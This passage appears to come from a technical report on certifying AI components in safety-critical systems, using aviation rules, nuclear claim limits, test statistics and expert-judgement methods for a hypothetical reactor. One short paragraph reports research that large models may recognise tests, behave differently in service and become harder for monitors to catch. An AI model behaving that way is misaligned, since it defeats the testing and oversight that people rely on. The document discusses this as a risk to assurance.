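The post also reports a proposal that would partly reverse the 2024 ban on reductions. If a developer showed that an AI system makes operations safer overall, a dedicated EASA board could lower the required assurance level by one step. This *net safety benefit* reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures and could not lower the requirement below a set floor.

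The argument for allowing a lower assurance level is that certification has traditionally been based on what happens when a system fails, with no credit for the accidents it prevents. If strict requirements keep a useful warning system out of the cockpit, people could die in accidents it would have prevented. But a lower assurance level means less rigorous development, which could undermine the benefit. Suppose that, over some number of flights, crews without an AI tool would have ten accidents of a certain kind. With the tool they have four, but the tool's own errors cause one more, so the total falls to five. If less rigorous development let the tool's errors cause seven accidents, the total would be eleven and the tool would do more harm than good. The board would therefore need to judge the benefit of the system as built to the lower standard.

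According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft also lets developers use off-the-shelf models, such as large language models, with strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of performance. EASA would still be unable to certify artificial general intelligence. These points, like the net safety benefit rule, come from the blog. EASA's announcement does not mention them or any change to the ban at levels A and B.

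EASA is developing binding rules separately. On 10 November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA intends it as a general framework that it can later extend across aviation. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, which broadly corresponds to Levels 1 and 2.

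Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal is meant to apply the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that this proposal was due in 2026, but in September Ryan still described it as a future step. An industry standard for AI in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983, is also unfinished. Its publication is planned for the end of 2026, according to workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

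Some developers are staying low on the scale. In September 2026, EASA picked ten finalists from 50 entries for its AI Olympics competition. One finalist, a system from Kairós Aeroespacial, helps a flight crew organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Kairós says the pilot still makes the decisions, which would put the system at about Level 1B.

### Classifying the technology as well as its use

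EASA's exclusion treats all supervised learning the same, although some learned models are much easier to analyse than others. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, accounts for this difference. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is a national edition identical to that report. The report's example scheme classifies systems by six ways of using AI and three classes of technology. The last column of the table applies the six uses to the chemical plant.

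| Usage level | How the plant uses the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside a safety system, where it can make decisions | AI decides when to shut the reactor down |
| A2 | Inside a safety system, without making decisions | AI checks the trip's sensor for faults |
| B1 | Only to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | AI helps engineers design the automatic trip |
| B2 | Only to develop a safety function that cannot decide automatically | AI helps engineers design an alarm for the operator |
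| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | AI adjusts the coolant and so changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | AI adjusts the dye from an isolated computer |

The technology classes describe how far engineers can assure the AI:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review it using existing functional safety standards.
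- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that fill the gap.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and no known methods fill the gap.

Parts of one product can be in different classes. The ordinary code that runs a neural network may be in Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be in Class II or III.

The combination of technology class and usage level determines what the plant can do. Class I technology can follow the existing standards at every usage level. Class II technology needs additional requirements at usage levels A1 to C. No suitable methods were known for Class III technology at those levels when the report came out. Any class is acceptable at usage level D because the AI cannot affect the safety function. This is also the only level at which the scheme allows a system to keep learning while it operates.

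A plant that follows TR 5469 has no recognised way to justify using Class III technology anywhere it could affect safety, although TR 5469 does not ban the technology. This exclusion is better founded than a ban on all AI, because it ends for a particular technology as soon as someone finds adequate methods, but it is also harder to apply. Two engineers could easily disagree about whether a new testing method is good enough to move a neural network from Class III to Class II, and the company would have an incentive to decide that it is.

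The scheme also shows that changing the plant can do more than changing the model. Suppose engineers fitted a mechanical stop to the coolant valve so that the AI could never reduce the flow below a safe minimum. If they could also show that nothing else the AI did could place a demand on the trip, the AI's use might move from C to D, and the class of its technology would no longer matter.

According to the report, mature functional safety standards do not yet cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, so it can contain requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says in a notice that the successor has the same scope, covering AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect equipment using AI, and AI tools for designing safety functions. The specification was still unfinished in mid-2026. The comment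 period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples of application, closed on 11 April, and ELISA still listed ISO 22440 as a draft in June.

### Capability and permission

An operator may also choose to allow a system less autonomy than the rules permit. For example, ExxonMobil lets the oil-field system that Zheng and colleagues describe only give advice, although the system could do more.

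Limiting the system's authority lets an engineer catch a mistake before anyone lowers the equipment into the well. This is not a fixed exclusion, and it handles the risk better than a demand for more evidence would. More tests might show that the system was usually right, but they would not let engineers undo the installation of wrongly sized equipment.

Aviation faces a similar question with air taxis that have no pilot on board. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong argues that regulators must define the authority under which intelligent machines operate, as well as certify the machines. For example, an air taxi may be able to calculate a new route in mid-flight, but someone has to decide whether it can take that route without approval.

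Under the ExxonMobil approach, the permitted level can be lower than the system's capability grade, whereas EASA sets its level by everything the system can do, including functions that go unused. A cockpit system that could act automatically might therefore count as Level 2 even if an airline told its pilots to use it only for advice. EASA's approach is safer where people might quietly start using the extra functions. A company that wants the lighter requirements for an adviser should remove the ability to act from the installed system, as the chemical plant could do by not connecting the AI to the valve.

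### The reactor's autonomy level

Under an exclusion like EASA's, the reactor's AI system should go no higher than Level 1B. A burst vessel could kill someone, so controlling the coolant would probably correspond to assurance level A or B, and the AI could not operate the valve. The ban on reductions would also prevent the company from using the trip to argue for a lower assurance level.

Even Level 1B would need justification. The system could propose coolant changes during steady production if the operator had a separate thermometer and enough time to reject a bad proposal, because these safeguards would make the system's errors less critical. The company should switch the proposals off during start-up, when the temperature might change too quickly for the operator to check them properly.

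Under scaled evidence, the system could reach Level 2A and change the coolant flow itself, with the operator able to check each decision. It would have to work slowly enough to allow those checks, perhaps choosing a new setting every ten minutes. If it moved the valve every second, nobody could keep up, and it would belong at a higher level. Level 3A would be a poor choice because a runaway reaction could leave the operator too little time to respond to an alert.

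The amount of evidence needed for Level 2A depends heavily on the trip. The company tolerates one burst vessel in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 per year. If its safety argument relies only on the trip, the greatest tolerable number of dangerous temperature rises, from all causes, is the tolerable accident frequency divided by the trip's probability of failure on demand. With a trip that fails once in 10,000 demands, this is:

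0.0001 per year ÷ 0.0001 = 1 per year

If dangerous rises happen at random and at a steady rate, three years without one would give 95 per cent confidence that they happen less than once a year. The company could not start by giving the AI control of the valve for three years, since that would assume the safety it was trying to demonstrate. It could first run the system at Level 1B and simulate what each rejected proposal would have done. That would be weaker evidence than real operation, but it could justify a closely supervised trial.

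With the original trip, which fails once in 1,000 demands, the limit falls to one dangerous rise in ten years. The company would need 30 years without a dangerous rise to reach the same confidence. Few companies would wait that long, and the software would change many times in that period. A scaled-evidence rule would therefore keep the AI at Level 1B too, unless the company improved the trip.

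## How much reliability may be claimed for an AI component?

Unless the company has unusually strong evidence, it should credit the reactor's AI layer with stopping at most nine in ten dangerous temperature rises when it makes its safety argument. That is not enough for the plant with the weaker trip, which needs the layer to stop 99 in 100. The AI system may be that good, but tests can show it only under assumptions that are hard to meet with machine learning. Claim limits therefore cap the credited figure, whatever the test results.

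### Claim limits in industry

Under IEC 61511, the process industries' standard for safety systems, a company may claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for an ordinary control system, which means a probability of failure on demand no lower than 0.1. To claim more, the company must design and manage the control system as a safety system.

If the company credits the AI layer with 0.1 and the trip fails once in 100 demands, the plant can expect a burst vessel once in 1,000 years:

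1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year

The target is once in 10,000 years, so the AI layer falls ten times short.

The company still needs evidence for the 0.1 figure. If the AI system missed three rises in ten, the true accident rate would be three times the calculated one. The company also shouldn't assume that the system will detect rises it causes itself. An AI controller that closes the coolant valve because it has misread the temperature is unlikely to detect the resulting rise.

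The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, is stricter. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), its guide for inspectors, starts from a claim no better than about 0.3 for any system that contains a computer. ONR chose 0.3 so that a claim of around 0.1 would clearly need a full justification.

For that justification, the operator must show that the developers followed good practice at every stage, from the first specification to the finished system. A team independent of the supplier must then examine the finished product, preferably with different methods. If this team finds many faults, the operator must have them corrected and also re-examine the whole development process, because whatever let those faults through may have let others through too.

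The best claim also depends on the system's safety class. ONR describes these figures as indicative:

| Class of system | Claim ONR would initially accept | Best claim if the evidence is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important to safety) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

ONR does not accept a claimed failure probability below 0.0001 for any single computer-based safety system, although it would consider a lower figure if software engineering improved enough to support one. These limits apply to computer-based systems in general, and ONR has no separate table for AI.

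Reliability claims are capped because software fails differently from simple hardware. Two identical pumps seldom break down on the same day, so a spare pump makes a plant much more reliable, but two copies of the same program, given the same readings, will make the same mistake. Writing a second program in a different way helps, but nobody knows by how much. ONR says it is still an open question, despite significant research, whether engineers can multiply the reliability figures for two complex computer-based systems.

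How much reliability to claim was a major issue in the design of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its reactor protection had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, typically with a failure probability of 0.001 per demand for the primary system and 0.0001 for the secondary. The designers could justify multiplying these because they claimed that the secondary system was simple hardware. Where a plant needs a failure probability below 0.0001 and a failure could release a lot of radioactive material, ONR still expects a simple hardware backup. It may accept two different computer-based systems as a special case.

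Operators also cannot get around the limit by combining small credits. Suppose the chemical plant had an AI forecaster, an AI alarm and an ordinary controller, and claimed 0.1 for each. If those figures were multiplied, the three systems together would appear to stop all but one rise in 1,000. Under ONR's guidance, the total credit for such lower-grade systems in one accident sequence should be no better than about 0.1. An operator who wants to claim more should expect inspectors to treat each of these systems as a safety system.

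### What failure-free tests can show

Suppose an AI layer has a probability *p* of failing on any one demand. Its chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*, and its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have confidence *C* that the true failure probability is below *p*, testers need enough tests that a system as bad as *p* would pass them all with a probability of at most 1 − *C*:

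(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Solving for the smallest number of tests gives:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

| Failure probability to support | Failure-free tests at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Dividing 3 by the claimed probability of failure per demand gives roughly the number of failure-free tests needed to support the claim at 95 per cent confidence. ONR recommends high confidence, such as 99 per cent, when tests form part of the justification for a system.

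If the AI layer failed once and the engineers left it alone, they would need 473 tests in total, rather than the 299 needed with no failures, to support a failure probability of no more than 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence. If they corrected the fault, they would have a new system and would need to start counting again.

The reactor overheats only about once a year, so 299 real demands would take about 299 years. The company would have to use simulated rises, and a fast simulator might get through 299 of them in a day. The number of tests is therefore not the main obstacle at this level of reliability. The harder part is meeting the assumptions behind the formula:

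- **The tests are independent.** If all 299 simulations are slight variations on one pump failure, they provide little more evidence than a single test. ONR also requires every test to start with the system in the same state.
- **The inputs are realistic.** Testers must draw them at random, with each kind of demand as common as it is in the real plant.
- **The system stays the same.** The version in the plant must be the one that passed, in the same configuration.

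Unrealistic test inputs can make a reliability estimate badly wrong. Suppose the temperature sensor drifts during 2 per cent of real rises, the simulator never includes this drift, and the AI system misses every rise in which it occurs. The system could pass 29,956 simulated tests, which would appear to support a failure probability of 0.0001, when the true probability was at least 0.02. Running more of the same simulations would not reveal the error.

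The formula also applies only to systems that respond to separate demands. An AI system that adjusts the coolant continuously has a failure rate per year instead. ONR's *Safety Related Systems and Instrumentation* (2023) normally assumes a rate no better than 0.1 failures a year for plant control instrumentation. For complex or novel technology that could start an accident, ONR suggests a rate that experience can quickly disprove. For instance, a control system that completes two years of commissioning without a failure might be assigned a rate of 0.5 a year.

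This is less cautious than it looks. If failures are random, two years without a failure give only 63 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.5 a year, and 95 per cent confidence only that it is below about 1.5 a year. ONR uses such a modest figure mainly because it forces the operator to rely on something else for safety. In the chemical plant, if an AI controller caused 0.5 dangerous rises a year, the vessel would burst once in 200 years with the weaker trip, which is 50 times too often.

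ONR also warns against dividing a system's failure rate evenly among its functions. If a controller with 100 actions fails once a year, the operator cannot assume that each action fails once a century, because one action may be responsible for every failure. When deciding how much protection an accident sequence needs, the operator should assume that the action triggering that sequence might be the one responsible.

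### Very high reliability

Aircraft systems are often required to fail less than once per billion hours. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets this requirement would take about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single copy. A thousand copies running continuously would need more than three centuries.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that the very low failure rates required of such software cannot feasibly be measured. They also considered whether developers could avoid the problem by writing several versions of a program and taking a vote among their outputs. This works only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates.

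*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how much confidence a failure-free record justifies. If an assessor starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and then sees it run for *T* hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is roughly *T* / (*T* + *t*). After 10,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 10,000 is therefore only about one half. Strong prior evidence, such as a rigorous development process, would raise this figure, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even combining all the available kinds of evidence would not justify the most extreme reliability claims.

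Engineers can partly get past this limit for conventional software because they can also study how it works. They have to rely much more on tests for machine learning, so the limit matters more there.

### Why the assumptions are harder to meet with AI

To count failures, testers have to know what a correct result is. AI developers often don't have a complete specification. If engineers could state the right answer for every input, they could probably program the system without AI, according to *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for ONR by the consultancy Adelard. In many uses a person has to judge each test result, which makes 46,000 tests impractical. The reactor is an easier case because a simulator can show whether the temperature stayed below the runaway point. But testers would still have to decide whether needless cooling that ruins a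 batch counts as a failure.

Learned models can also behave irregularly between test points. Engineers testing conventional software concentrate on boundary values, such as the temperature at which an alarm should sound, because they can usually predict from the code how the software will behave between them. Adelard notes that AI algorithms have shown defects far from any expected boundary.

Random testing avoids this problem only if the tests match real demands, because it does not rely on predicting what happens between test points. A simulator is always an approximation, so the engineers must assume that the AI system would respond to a real temperature rise much as it did to a similar simulated one. This assumption is reasonable for a simple trip that compares one reading with a fixed limit, but less so for a neural network, whose answer could change if the sensor were slightly noisier.

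Updates can also invalidate the evidence for an AI component's reliability. When engineers correct conventional software, they can often show which parts the change affects and repeat only the relevant tests. But retraining a model can change its behaviour on any input, and according to Adelard even the order of the training data can significantly affect the result. Every retrained version therefore needs a full set of tests. If the plant rents its model from a provider that updates it every month, the evidence could become outdated every month, so the contract should let the plant keep a fixed version.

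A large general-purpose model that recognises a test may also behave differently in service, and monitors may not catch the difference. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports evidence from pre-deployment testing that several of the properties that let monitors catch an AI system's misbehaviour are weakening.

AI also fits poorly into ONR's two-part justification. Developers disagree about what good practice is, and it changes quickly. Even perfect compliance with good practice would not remove faults at each stage, as it does in conventional development, because nobody can trace a particular error to a particular part of the model. The independent team therefore has little to examine except the model's outputs. Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software. It describes AI as difficult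 to specify and test in all but the simplest applications.

This is a good argument for giving an AI component less credit than ordinary software of the same class, but it does not establish a particular number. For a narrow protective function with a clear measure of success and a fixed model, 0.1 seems a reasonable maximum. For a general-purpose model that the provider can change, it would be safer to claim nothing.

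### Estimating an AI component's reliability directly

Some researchers have tried to replace the general cap with a measured figure for each model. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to estimate the probability that a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, will misclassify the next input it receives in real use.

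The method divides all possible inputs into small cells. For each cell, the assessors estimate what share of real inputs will fall there and how often the model will misclassify an input from that cell. They multiply the two and add up the results:

probability of error = sum over all cells of (share of inputs × error rate in the cell)

For example, suppose that 90 per cent of the reactor's temperature rises are slow and the AI system misses 0.1 per cent of them, while 10 per cent are fast and it misses 2 per cent. The overall probability of a miss is:

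0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029

A test set with equal numbers of slow and fast rises would have given an estimate of 0.0105, more than three times as high. The lower estimate has the advantage of reflecting real use, whereas ordinary accuracy scores often come from data that do not.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on an artificial problem posed by Siemens Mobility, in which a model had to sort points in a square into two categories. They divided the square into 62,500 cells. The model's error rate on an ordinary test set was 1.8 per cent, but their method estimated the probability of error at about 0.49 per cent. The estimates differed by a factor of almost four even on such a simple problem, so a company could be tempted to choose the method that gave the better figure.

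Images are much harder because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data. For two standard small-image datasets, the researchers had to compress the data and examine only a sample of cells. The average error rate across those cells was higher than on the ordinary test set, which suggests that small changes to the images often caused mistakes.

The method also depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the available data represent real use, which Zhao and colleagues admit may not be true. For cells that contain no data, it decides the correct answer by a vote among the model's own predictions, assuming that the model does better than random guessing. If the model is consistently wrong in such a cell, the vote will mark its errors as correct. Rare accident conditions are the most likely to have no data, so the method could be least reliable in the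 conditions that matter most to a safety argument.

An error rate per input still has to be converted into a probability of failure on demand. A camera may take dozens of nearly identical pictures of one obstacle, and these are not independent tests. Zhao and colleagues therefore count only the picture in which an object first appears. For the reactor, the company would have to work out how many wrong forecasts in a row would leave a temperature rise unanswered.

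Many models also produce confidence scores, but Adelard advises against treating these scores as probabilities or using them in reliability calculations.

Direct estimates can still help a company compare two versions of a model, find the conditions in which a model performs badly, and reject one that is too unreliable for even a credit of 0.1. They are not yet a sound reason to exceed a claim limit, because their confidence bounds cover sampling error but not the chance that the assumptions are wrong.

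### Needing less trust

The alternative is to design the plant so that it relies very little on the AI system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call this the dependability perspective. Designers surround the AI with simpler systems, some of them conventionally engineered, so that several layers would have to fail before anyone was harmed. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with the trustworthiness perspective, in which developers try to justify confidence in the AI itself through careful training, testing and internal safeguards.

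A pure dependability argument gives the AI component no credit for safety, while a pure trustworthiness argument relies on it fully. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both and expect most real systems to fall in between. They favour the dependability end because learned models are hard to understand. Engineers have long used similar methods to include commercial software of uncertain quality in critical systems.

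Layered defences are seriously limited because a guard has to recognise danger, and sometimes only AI can do that. The reactor's trip needs one temperature reading, but a guard for a self-driving car may need to recognise other vehicles, which takes machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest guarding that guard with a simpler or different system, and so on until the last layer is conventional. They also suggest dividing the operating conditions into small sets and using different kinds of sensors or models. These measures reduce the trust needed in each AI component, but the safety argument still depends partly on the reliability of AI perception.

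A guard can also remove much of the benefit of using AI. If it allows only a narrow range of coolant settings, the AI system has little room to improve on an ordinary controller. Adelard points out that if every permitted setting is safe, a random number generator would be safe too. The company must therefore show both that the AI system's mistakes are harmless and that it does its job better than an ordinary controller.

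For the reactor, the dependability approach is clearly better, because a simple guard can measure the danger directly. The company could close the tenfold gap with a mechanical valve that empties the vessel into a tank of cold water when the pressure gets too high. If the valve failed no more than once in 10 demands, the plant would just meet its target:

1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 per year

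The valve would have to be independent of both the AI system and the trip. A second AI model would be a poor choice for this layer, because the company could not simply multiply the two reliability claims.

A better valve, which failed only once in 100 demands, would let the plant meet the target with no credit for the AI layer at all:

1 per year × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

The company could then retrain the model without proving again that it catches nine rises in ten. It would only need to show that the new version did not cause dangerous rises more often than the old one.

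## How are expert judgements turned into limits?

A company can turn expert judgement into a limit by asking specialists how likely a measurable failure is, combining their answers, and comparing the result with a threshold it chose in advance. It needs their judgement because tests leave some questions open, such as whether a reactor simulator behaves enough like the real one.

Suppose the company asks five specialists how likely it is that the reactor's AI system has a probability of failure on demand below 0.1. They answer 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. The company's rule is that the AI may move the coolant valve only if the combined answer is at least 0.90. A plain average gives 0.83, so the AI may only propose changes. If the company instead gives the same answers weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the combined answer is 0.91 and the AI may move the valve.

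### Framing the question

Asking a panel "How far do you trust this system?" works poorly because people understand trust so differently. In *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues*, Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022) asked an international panel about trust in AI and barriers to its adoption. The replies contained 248 concepts, which the researchers sorted into 33 groups, including reliability, privacy and government policy. These groups provided a vocabulary for the next stage of the study but did not set any limits.

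A better question is about an event that somebody could count. For the reactor, it might be: "Out of the next 1,000 dangerous temperature rises during steady production, with this version of the software and both sensors working, how many would the AI fail to stop?" Everyone on the panel also needs the same written description of the plant, since differing assumptions were one reason the specialists disagreed in the driverless pod experiment.

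The company must also decide how finely to divide the question. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that smaller questions are easier to answer and show where the risk comes from. But experts may each imagine a different mechanism, and their combined estimates may then not describe any coherent scenario. The reactor panel could consider sensor faults and forecasting errors separately, but only if its members agreed on what each category included.

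### Choosing experts and eliciting ranges

The reactor panel should include people who understand the chemistry, the sensors, machine learning and the operators' work. Who appoints them also matters, because that person or body can largely determine the answer by choosing the experts carefully.

Professional standing does not guarantee good probability judgements. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Roughly, an expert is statistically accurate if the truth falls outside their 90 per cent ranges about one time in ten.

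Experts should therefore give ranges as well as best guesses. A common format, meant to reduce overconfidence, asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident the expert is that the true value lies within the range.

Three widely used methods differ mainly in how the experts interact:

- **Delphi:** experts answer a questionnaire separately. A coordinator sends back an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their estimates over one or more rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior colleague to dominate, but experts have less chance to question each other.
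- **IDEA** (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate): experts first make private estimates, then discuss them as a group and privately revise them. The coordinator combines the revised estimates mathematically, so nobody has to agree.
- **SHELF** (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework): experts also start with private judgements, but a facilitator then helps the group agree on one probability distribution. It should represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The result depends heavily on the facilitator.

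IDEA seems the best fit for the reactor because the expert who said 0.60 can hear the others' arguments and still record a dissenting number. Under SHELF, the objection might appear in the written account, but the company would see only one final distribution.

### Using IDEA to quantify AI risk

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI use IDEA to estimate how much large language models add to risks such as cyberattacks. They describe an attack as a series of steps and estimate the risk without AI. They then ask experts how the probability of each step, the number of attacks and the damage would change if attackers had a model with a given level of ability.

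For example, they might name a coding task and ask experts to suppose that it is the hardest one a model can solve more than nine times in ten. The experts then estimate how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to the model could develop a certain type of malware. They do this for about five levels of difficulty. A simulation then draws repeatedly from their estimates, giving each expert equal weight, to produce a distribution of possible yearly harm. A developer or regulator can compare this distribution with a risk threshold.

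Building one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills. Murray and colleagues therefore also tried having a language model play the parts of five cybersecurity specialists. Its estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups. Its estimates from two different benchmarks of similar skills were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This is evidence that the model is consistent, but its estimates could still be wrong.

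The work deals with people misusing AI, not with AI controllers failing, so its numbers don't apply to the reactor. The chemical company could still use the same procedure.

### Combining the answers

Combining two experts' ranges by averaging their ends can give absurd results. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of one expert whose 90 per cent range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either range and overlaps neither. Averaging the experts' probability distributions instead keeps both ranges possible.

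Best guesses have a similar problem. In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but the true number was 200. When the researchers combined the experts' full distributions and then took the middle value, it was close to 200.

Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that adding experts can make an average of single-number forecasts worse, because extreme errors are common enough to disrupt it. Adding experts helps when they give probabilities. The reactor panel avoids this problem because all five members give a probability for the same claim, and averaging those probabilities is equivalent to combining the members' distributions at that point.

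Whether every expert should count equally is more controversial. Roger Cooke's *classical model* weights experts by how well they answer *calibration questions*, whose true answers the experts don't know but the organisers know or will learn later. It scores each expert on two things. *Statistical accuracy* measures whether the true answers fall inside and outside the expert's ranges as often as they should. *Informativeness* is higher when the ranges are narrower. The weight is proportional to the product:

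weight ∝ statistical accuracy × informativeness

In the usual version, experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight.

An expert who gives accurate 90 per cent ranges for ten independent calibration questions has about a one in four chance of missing two or more answers, so two misses are no cause for concern. The chance of missing seven or more is about 1 in 110,000, so an expert who did that would probably get no weight. The informativeness score rewards narrower ranges, which stops experts from gaming the test with enormous ones. Informativeness scores vary much less between experts than accuracy scores do, so they mainly distinguish between experts who are already accurate.

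### Does performance weighting work?

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) compared weighting experts by their performance on calibration questions with weighting them equally, using 33 professional studies. Performance weighting scored better in 32 of them when tested on the same questions used to set the weights. Because that test favours performance weighting, they also set the weights using 80 per cent of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting still scored better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, the chance of it scoring better in at least 26 would be about 1 in 1,000.

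Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 42 because its ranges were narrower. Its average score for statistical accuracy on the held-back questions was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weighting. Neither score is bad, since a perfectly accurate assessor would average 0.5.

A narrower distribution can raise a panel's confidence above 0.90 without making that figure more reliable. The published comparisons therefore support performance weighting as a way to get more informative estimates, but they do not show that a weighted answer of 0.91 is safer to act on than an equal-weight answer of 0.83.

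Earlier tests gave mixed results. Colson and Cooke report that Clemen found performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which was not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but no significant difference when they expanded the set to 40. These tests removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer.

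Colson and Cooke argue that this procedure is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert says a coin has a 0.8 chance of landing heads, another says 0.2, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight and their combined prediction is 0.5. If one tail is removed, the first expert seems to have done four times as well as the second. The weighted prediction for heads rises to 0.68, so the removed tail, which is then used to test the prediction, is given a probability of only 0.32. Removing a head has the same effect in reverse. The objection is convincing, though it doesn't prove that performance weighting would have done better in a fairer test.

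Critics also doubt that calibration questions measure the relevant expertise. Someone might know the failure history of ordinary controllers very well and still misjudge a neural network. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), a reply to an evaluation by Bolger and Rowe, objects that they did not use the extensive public data on expert performance. Bolger and Rowe answered with *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), whose full title states that only experimental evidence will settle the matter.

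Part of this dispute has narrowed. Cooke and colleagues randomly reshuffled answers among the members of each panel and found that chance could not explain the differences between experts, so some people are better at these judgements. However, Cooke invented the model and co-wrote both large comparisons, so more independent tests would be valuable. Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, say that researchers still disagree about the merits of weighting. The choice of score is also unsettled. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) applied five measures of accuracy to 6,864 expert estimates and found that the measures behaved differently.

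### Applying the decision rule

For the reactor, the rule compares the panel's combined probability with 0.90. Several reasonable ways of combining the same five answers give different decisions:

| Method | Combined probability | What the AI may do |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.83 | Propose |
| Equal weights, leaving out the lowest answer | 0.89 | Propose |
| Middle answer (median) | 0.90 | Act |
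| Weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 | 0.91 | Act |
| Most cautious expert | 0.60 | Propose |

The weighted result only just passes. If the company gave the fifth expert a weight of 4 per cent instead of zero, and reduced the other weights in proportion, the result would fall below 0.90. Nobody can measure expertise that precisely from ten or so calibration questions, so a company that let the AI act because of the difference between 0.91 and 0.90 would be relying on false precision.

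The company should therefore choose both the threshold and the weighting method before it sees any answers. Otherwise a manager who wants the AI to act could look for a weighting method that gives a passing result. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar commitment for advanced AI, in which each tier specifies in advance which responses will follow. The memo, based on a meeting of experts, favours numerical estimates where possible but recommends systematic scenarios where the margins of error are unacceptably large.

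A sensible rule for the reactor would let the AI act only if the panel's combined estimate passed under both equal and performance weights. If the two weightings gave different results, the AI would stay at the lower level of authority while the company gathered more evidence. This rule would keep the AI in an advisory role for now. It would sometimes delay a useful system, but a delay does little harm compared with a burst vessel.

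### How much does 90 per cent confidence support?

Even if the panel passed, its 90 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1 would not justify using 0.1 in the safety case. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) shows how much higher the failure probability could be once the remaining 10 per cent doubt is included.

Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − *x* that the failure probability is below *y*. The doubt is *x*. The expert hasn't said how far below *y* the probability might be, or how bad the system would be if the claim were wrong. In the worst case, the failure probability is right at *y* if the claim is true, and the system fails every time if the claim is false. The chance that it fails on the next demand is then:

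(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*

With 90 per cent confidence in a failure probability of 0.1, both *x* and *y* are 0.1:

0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19

The safety case can therefore count on the AI system to stop only 81 per cent of dangerous rises, not 90 per cent. With one dangerous rise a year and a trip that fails once in 100 demands, the plant could expect a burst vessel about once in 530 years instead of once in 1,000:

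1 per year × 0.19 × 0.01 = 0.0019 per year

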